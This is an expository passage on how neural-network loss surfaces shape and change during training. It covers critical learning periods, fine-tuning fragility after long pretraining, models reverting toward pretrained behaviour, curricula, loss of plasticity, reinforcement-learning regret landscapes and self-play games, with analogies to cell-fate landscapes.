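In deep linear networks, a deficit can persist even if retraining removes all the training error. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, trained such networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table of numbers. Some networks first trained on a table with ten patterns. The final table combined five independent patterns, and training used 2,000 of its 10,000 entries.

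A long enough first task left networks with two or three layers worse at predicting the missing entries, even after 30,000 more epochs. The effect was larger in the three-layer networks. A one-layer network was unaffected, but only because it could never predict missing entries. Starting with a table of two patterns did no harm.

Many tables fit the 2,000 visible entries. A deep network that starts from small weights tends to find one with few patterns, which is usually the right kind. A network that has already learned many patterns can fit the new entries without discarding the extra ones. With 4,000 visible entries, the extra patterns no longer fit, and the networks recovered completely from what had looked like a lasting commitment.

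Kleinman and colleagues built a network with two parallel pathways, like two eyes, and stopped one from learning for the first 150 epochs. The other pathway learned everything, and the blocked one contributed almost nothing even after training resumed. This division of labour was permanent, but the network as a whole still learned the correct function, so its performance showed no critical period.

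### Longer pretraining and later tuning

Language models change tasks in a similar way, on a much larger scale. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune them, training them further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions and good answers. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions and 2 per cent worse on a set of science questions. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

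The longer-trained model was easier to damage, not harder to move. When Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, those with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. This agrees with what Kwok and colleagues found for BERT on two tasks.

They also explain the effect with a two-layer linear network. Suppose its weight matrices are d × d and noise of strength γ disturbs every weight. In the simplest case, learning a mode of strength s changes the squared error after the disturbance by

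s(2dγ² − s).

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, the term 2dγ² is 2. Learning a mode of strength 4 lowers the error after the disturbance by 8. Learning a mode of strength 1 lowers the error of the undisturbed network but raises the error after the disturbance by 1, because the noise also disrupts the new mode. Since the network learns strong modes first, further training eventually increases the error after the disturbance while still improving the undisturbed network.

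Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, reproduced the effect in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters but attributed it mainly to a different cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, and the smaller steps let the model settle where the loss surface is more sharply curved. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the damage from fine-tuning stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant, then rose suddenly when the rate began to fall.

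This timing is good evidence that the learning rate matters, though Rofin and colleagues say they have not shown causation. The learning rate is probably not the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues had lowered it to zero in all their small models, and those with more pretraining were still more fragile.

The route during fine-tuning matters too. In four models with a billion parameters each, Rofin and colleagues compared runs that had reached the same training loss on the new task. The models trained with a lower learning rate had kept more of their general abilities, so runs that ended at the same height on the new surface had stopped at different points on it.

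A model that sits higher on the pretraining loss surface can do better after fine-tuning than one that sits lower. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay while pretraining models of up to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. For a billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with long pretraining, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best average on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

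### Drifting back towards pretrained behaviour

Old behaviour can also return after fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 desirable examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 opposite examples. During the second stage, scores for positivity or safety fell quickly and then levelled off. Models that had seen more desirable examples started this stage with higher scores but finished with lower ones. The early drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

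Ji and colleagues compare this to a spring. In their theory, the pretraining data hold the model's behaviour in place because they far outnumber the fine-tuning data, and a disturbance mostly displaces what the model learned from the fine-tuning data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples.

The theory describes a model fitted to all the datasets together, but in the experiments only the newest data determined the slope, so pretraining could pull the model back only through the weights it had produced. Comparing the model to a simple spring also doesn't explain why the scores crossed. If the score described a model's whole state, a model that started with a higher score could approach a lower-scoring one under the same training but not fall below it. Models with more desirable training must have differed in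 some way the score didn't capture, which made them easier to reverse.

Ji and colleagues also saved three copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning and trained each to imitate another's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. They conclude that going back is easier than going forward. But the two directions used different texts, and the earlier copy's answers may have been easier to predict. A fairer test would train in both directions to the same target score and count the steps each takes.

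## Models and experiments in which the surface moves

Fine-tuning usually replaces the loss surface once. In other training runs the objective keeps changing while the network learns, because developers reorder the data or add tasks, or because the network's own actions determine the data it receives next. The height of the surface is then L(w, t), which depends on the time t as well as the weights w. A still drawing shows this surface at only one moment, and the bottom of a valley may have moved by the time the network could reach it.

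### A ball on a tipping curve

The two-valley curve V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx moves when its tilt h changes. At h = 0 the valleys are equally deep and lie at −1 and 1, with a ridge at 0. As the tilt slowly rises, a ball in the left-hand valley moves to the right only when that valley disappears at h = 0.385. If the tilt then falls just as slowly, the ball stays on the right until h passes −0.385. Between these two values, the ball's position depends on the history of the tilt, an effect called hysteresis, so the shape of the curve alone doesn't determine which valley holds the ball.

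If the tilt h changes faster, the ball lags behind. It passes the middle at a tilt of about 0.40 when h rises by 0.001 per unit of time, and at about 0.47 when h rises ten times as fast, which is more than 8 units of time after its valley disappeared.

A strong tilt can also be too brief to have a lasting effect. At a tilt of 0.6 the only valley is on the right, and a ball that starts at −1 takes about 3.2 units of time to reach 0. If the tilt returns to zero after 3 units, the ball has only reached about −0.1. The ridge reappears just ahead of the ball, which rolls back to −1. A tilt that lasts 3.5 units moves the ball to the right permanently. A tilt of 0.4 also removes the left-hand valley, but it has to last about 17 units to have the same effect. The stem cells that turned back after only 12 hours of the WNT drug may have done so for a similar reason.

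### Transitions, pursuits and captures

*Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model* sorts cases of a moving surface into types. In its model, the strength of the interactions between two genes, or of outside signals, changes while the simulated cell is still moving.

In a *transition*, the attractor that holds the cell disappears and the cell moves to another one, as the ball does when the tilt slowly passes 0.385. In the simulated example, the new attractor appeared some time before the cell moved to it. The old attractor also drifted away from the cell before vanishing, so the cell was already no longer at rest when the attractor disappeared.

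In a *pursuit*, the cell moves towards an attractor that is itself moving. The attractor can overtake the cell, which then turns back, so a gene's activity can rise and fall even though no valley has appeared or disappeared. Pursuits may explain the pulses of gene activity that pass through nuclei in the rear part of an early fruit fly embryo.

In a *capture*, the boundary between two basins moves past the cell, which then heads for a different attractor. The boundary may belong to a newly created valley, or an existing boundary may shift without any bifurcation. In one simulated capture with no preceding bifurcation, the cell's path crossed itself, which is impossible for a ball rolling down a still surface. The example of the ball on a briefly tilted surface combines two of the types, since the ball begins a transition and the returning ridge then captures it.

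A sharp turn in a cell's path therefore does not show that a bifurcation happened, or when. The same caution applies to sharp turns in a training run whose data are changing. The list of types comes from simulations of only two genes, and larger systems may behave differently.

### Cells that reshape the surface

In these examples an outside condition moves the surface, but in a tissue the cells can move it themselves. Boukacem, Mani and Francois (2026), in *Sandscapes*, distinguish surfaces that change on an outside schedule, sometimes called seascapes, from "sandscapes", which the cells reshape as they move, much as sand grains reshape a dune.

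In their model, each possible fate attracts cells, and its pull weakens as more cells take it. Suppose 90 cells have taken fate A, 10 have taken fate B, and the two fates are far apart. For a new cell midway between them, B's pull is nine times as strong as A's.

Boukacem and colleagues let 500 simulated cells settle into three fates and then removed all the cells from two of them. This left the third fate overcrowded, and its attractor vanished. Its cells moved back to the middle and divided among the three fates again, in much the same order as before. They reversed their commitment without being pushed, because the landscape had changed.

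A steady supply of new cells near one fate made the surface swing back and forth at first, then settle close to a point where two bifurcations meet. At this point the attractor near the new cells is about to vanish, and the route out of it can switch between the other two fates. This is the binary flip that Sáez and colleagues and Fontaine and colleagues found in landscapes fitted to real cells. A fixed surface would need finely adjusted conditions to stay in this arrangement, but here the arrangement maintains itself because an excess of cells in either fate tips the surface towards the other.

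The model also produced a tree of mouse blood cells close to the textbook one. It started from an average stem cell and used data on mature cells but none on the intermediate types. But Boukacem and colleagues assume that every fate suppresses itself, and they have not identified the signals that would do this in blood. The growing populations in their model also tend to contain many uncommitted cells, whereas adult blood has few.

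The surface in this model moves only from the point of view of a single cell. For a fixed number of cells, the whole population has one height,

E = −Σ_μ ln Σ_m exp(−β|x_m − ξ_μ|²),

where x_m is the state of cell m, ξ_μ is a fate, and β sets how quickly a fate's pull weakens with distance. Apart from noise, the cells' motion always lowers E, and the formula for E does not change with time. If the ball represents the whole population, it therefore rolls down a still surface. Adding or removing cells changes this larger surface too.

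Contact between neighbours can also reshape a cell's landscape. *Environmental and cell-cell signaling shape developmental trajectories across morphogenetic landscapes* (Hareesh and Sinha, 2026) models a row of cells that has to form two blocks, A and B. Each cell has a quartic landscape, and a morphogen that fades along the row tilts it towards one fate or the other. The tilt is weakest in the middle, where the boundary should form. Without contact between neighbours, the cells formed a reliable boundary only if their landscapes were close to the point where one valley becomes two, and even then they took a long time.

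Hareesh and Sinha then added a signal between touching cells of different types that temporarily merges each cell's two valleys into one. Cells surrounded by their own type keep their fate, while those at the boundary can switch, and the boundary drifts towards the middle. With this signal, the row formed two blocks over a wide range of settings, with the boundary at most one cell out of place. If the surface had stayed fixed after each cell committed, the early mistakes would have remained.

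### Changing the order or weight of the data

When a developer schedules changes to the training data in advance, the loss surface becomes a seascape, meaning that it moves during training. Developers normally shuffle the data, so the mixture stays about the same throughout. In curriculum learning, they instead present the data in a chosen order, often from easy to hard.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They shuffled the text samples or sorted them by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by verb variety. For the largest model, they compared only shuffling and sorting by verb variety. They then fitted a single model of training phases to runs with all the orderings, as Hu, Chen and colleagues had done for runs with different random seeds.

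The runs passed through the same sequence of phases, and the order of the data mainly changed how long each phase lasted. In landscape terms, the curricula changed the ball's speed but did not open a new valley. This evidence is fairly coarse because the phases come from 14 summary measures of the weights, and a single model with five phases could hide differences between the orderings.

Smaller models trained more steadily on sorted text, but the difference was smaller at 410 million parameters. In a small model, reversing the order when sorting by verb variety removed much of the gain in accuracy. Sorting also changed when text from each source appeared in training. For example, sorting by word frequency put more computer code early and more web text late, so the effects may not come from difficulty.

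The order of training data can matter even when the selection stays the same. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), researchers took the data that three curricula had used up to their best checkpoints, shuffled them and trained new models on them. These models did better than one trained on all the data in random order, but worse than those trained on the same selection in its original order.

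A rising training loss doesn't necessarily mean that a network is getting worse. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) describes curricula based on estimates of how much each example affects training. These curricula beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points for one type of language model and 4.62 for another. They also caused severe spikes in the training loss, but these did not correlate significantly with the models' final performance.

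Lavin and Ruiz-García (2024), in *Dynamical loss functions shape landscape topography and improve learning*, moved the surface deliberately. They trained small networks to sort points into the three arms of a spiral, and gave extra weight to the errors on each arm in turn. This moves the valleys that lead to the best solutions, but the solutions stay where they are, because reweighting the points makes little difference to a network that has almost no loss on any of them. In the two-parameter network, by contrast, reweighting the examples moved the valley floor itself.

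In the second half of each period, the valley narrowed and rose, and the loss increased even though the network was moving downhill. When the largest curvature passed the stability threshold of 2/η, the network began to bounce between the walls, first between two positions and then four, but its accuracy kept improving. Networks trained this way classified new points better than those trained with fixed weights, and small networks gained most. But if the swings were too strong and too slow, results got worse and networks could forget what they had learned.

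### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

In continual learning, a network learns one task after another, often without further training on the old data. Its performance on earlier tasks can then collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) gives two immediate causes: steps that reduce the loss on the new task raise it on old ones, and changes to the final layer shift the boundaries between classes that the network had already learned. Once the old data are gone, they no longer maintain the old valley in the loss surface, so the network can forget without crossing a ridge.

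A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that it gradually becomes worse at learning new tasks, even if it still remembers the old ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) studies this in long sequences of tasks and proposes resetting little-used units.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, asked whether loss of plasticity depends on how abruptly the tasks change. They trained a network to memorise random labels for pictures of handwritten digits, and repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. When the labels changed suddenly, the network's accuracy on the training pictures fell from 100 per cent to chance after 50 tasks.

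They then blended the old labels into the new ones in steps. Changing the labels suddenly, in a single step, led to a marked drop in accuracy after about 20 tasks. Two steps helped somewhat, and with 50 steps accuracy stayed almost perfect throughout. A small language model that had to learn a series of ciphers showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the speed of change matters, although blending may also help by undoing some of the network's overconfidence, since halfway between two sets of labels the network has to give every label the same probability.

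Liu and Mou also proved that gradient descent can follow a minimum through a large total change if each step is small enough to leave the network in the same basin. The experiments are more convincing than this proof, which assumes that the basin curves upwards in every direction and that each change only stretches or turns the surface slightly. Trained networks usually have level directions, and real changes in the data can make a valley rise or disappear. In the quartic, the left-hand valley vanishes when the tilt reaches 0.385, however slowly the tilt changes.

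Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, explain why a network that has lost plasticity may not recover by itself. They describe regions of parameter space that gradient descent cannot leave, whatever the data. In one kind, some units give the same extreme response to every input, so the loss has no slope along their incoming weights. In another kind, several units are identical and stay identical, as in saddle-to-saddle learning. These regions have no counterpart in Waddington's drawing, where a harder pull on the ropes could reshape any part of the ground.

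The two-parameter network has a region of this kind, the line a = b, where the product is never negative. This doesn't matter while the target is positive, but a network on the line can never learn a target of −1.

Ordinary training also moves this network towards the line, because SGD on the mixed targets of 0.5 and 1.5 slowly evens out the two weights. With a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at (2, ½) takes about 2,400 steps to become as balanced as (1.001, 0.999). Learning a target of −1 then takes about 78 steps, compared with 6 from the starting point. This slowdown can't be predicted from the loss on the first task, because the valley floor is level.

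Joudaki and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in larger networks, where compressing internal features helps on one fixed task but leads towards these traps. To test how hard the traps are to escape, they enlarged trained networks by copying units. The copies stayed identical under both SGD and Adam. In simple networks, a single step with noise 1 per cent as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also separated them. Vision transformers escaped too, but did not move far away. Such traps are more like the top of a ridge than the bottom of a valley, since a slight sideways push can be enough to leave.

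### Agents that generate their own data

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the agent's policy, which is the rule for choosing its actions. As the policy changes, the agent visits different places and collects different data, so one might expect the surface to move too.

In a fixed environment, however, it need not. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use a height called regret,

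G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R(w) is the average total reward of the policy with weights w and R_max is the best possible average. If the environment, the rewards and the distribution of starting positions stay the same, G depends only on w. The agent's new data tell it about a different part of the same surface.

Old data can also provide information about a new policy if it is reweighted. If the old policy had a 10 per cent chance of choosing the moves in an episode and the new policy has a 30 per cent chance, that episode counts three times in the estimate of the new policy's regret.

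Elliott and colleagues trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and at a random position in the others. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly. Their agents typically went through three phases, and the table shows the average LLC in each phase over 25 runs.

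| Phase | Policy | Average LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Between phases, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose as the agents moved from simple policies to complex ones. An agent stopped in phase 2 would seem to have learned the task if tested with the cheese in the corner, but would often miss cheese placed elsewhere. Within phase 3, the LLC drifted down again while the policy hardly changed.

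Agents can skip the middle phase. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for the main experiment because those settings most often produced both transitions. They also varied the discount factor, which sets how much a delay reduces the reward. Arriving ten steps later reduces the reward by 26 per cent at a factor of 0.97, but by only 10 per cent at 0.99. With a factor of 0.99 and the cheese at a random position in 60 or 70 per cent of episodes, every agent skipped phase 2. All these agents were still heading for the same best behaviour, so skipping the phase changed only their route to it.

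Elliott and colleagues predicted the rise in LLC by extending the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret and examples with episodes. The extension requires that no episode's return can exceed the best policy's average return from the same starting position, which rules out many games of chance. It is still unclear how the theory relates to SGD, both here and in ordinary training.

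### Games without a shared surface

The regret surface moves if the environment contains another learner. In self-play, for example, an agent trains against copies of itself, so the opponent it has to beat changes as it improves.

A very small game shows what can happen. One player controls x and tries to make the product xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make it large. If both follow their own slopes,

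dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x.

Each player always moves downhill on its own loss surface, but together they move in a circle, so there is no shared surface on which they move downhill. With separate steps of size 0.1, they spiral outwards, ending each circuit of about 63 steps about 37 per cent further from the centre. Adding a penalty for large values to each player's loss, ½x² for one and ½y² for the other, turns the motion into the whirlpool used earlier to explain flux, with w = 1.

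Like the two players in the game, the weights a and b in the two-parameter network each change the slope that the other follows. But both weights reduce the same loss, so their joint motion has a surface. The cells in *Sandscapes* also share a surface, even though they compete for fates, so competition alone does not cause circulation. The game has no shared surface because raising y pushes x down while raising x pushes y up, and a shared surface would require these two effects to be equal.

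In a game where stronger players beat weaker ones fairly consistently, an agent trained by self-play can keep improving against all its earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, however, learning to beat an opponent who favours rock makes a player vulnerable to scissors, so self-play can cycle. Lower regret against the current opponent is therefore not enough to show progress, and an agent has to be tested against older opponents as well.

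### When a still surface is good enough

One can often tell whether a fixed landscape is an adequate picture by comparing how long the objective takes to change noticeably with how long the network would take to settle if the objective stopped changing.

Suppose a single weight w has the loss ½(w − c)², and the target c keeps switching between −1 and 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight covers about two-thirds of the distance to a fixed target in 10 steps. The table shows how far the weight eventually swings.

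| Time between switches | Range of w |
|---|---|
| 1 step | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| 10 steps | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| 100 steps | −1.00 to 1.00 |

When the target switches at every step, the weight stays near 0, the bottom of the average surface. A still drawing can therefore describe ordinary training on shuffled data, even though each batch has a slightly different surface. When the target switches every 100 steps, the weight reaches each new bottom long before the next switch, so a separate still drawing for each target works well. At 10 steps, neither kind of drawing is right, because the target switches while the weight is still moving toward it. The toggle-switch study describes a similar problem in cells, where neither signals nor gene activity should be treated as fixed when they change at similar speeds.

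Researchers could apply this test to a real network by copying it at a checkpoint, training the copy with the data and objective held fixed, and measuring how long its outputs take to settle. The settling time can differ between directions in parameter space. With a step size of 0.01, a displacement shrinks substantially in one step where the curvature is 100, but takes about 10,000 steps to do so where the curvature is 0.01. A network can therefore keep up with a changing objective across a steep valley while falling far behind along the valley floor.

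The settling time also grows as a valley becomes shallower, so the test is most likely to fail just before a valley disappears. That is why the ball on the tipping curve could keep up with its valley for most of the rise and still cross late. Even if the test passes at every checkpoint, researchers still need to know the history, because a ball that has settled completely at h = 0 may be in either valley. To check whether the network's function depends on its history, they could run a schedule of changes forwards and then backwards, and compare the function at matching points.
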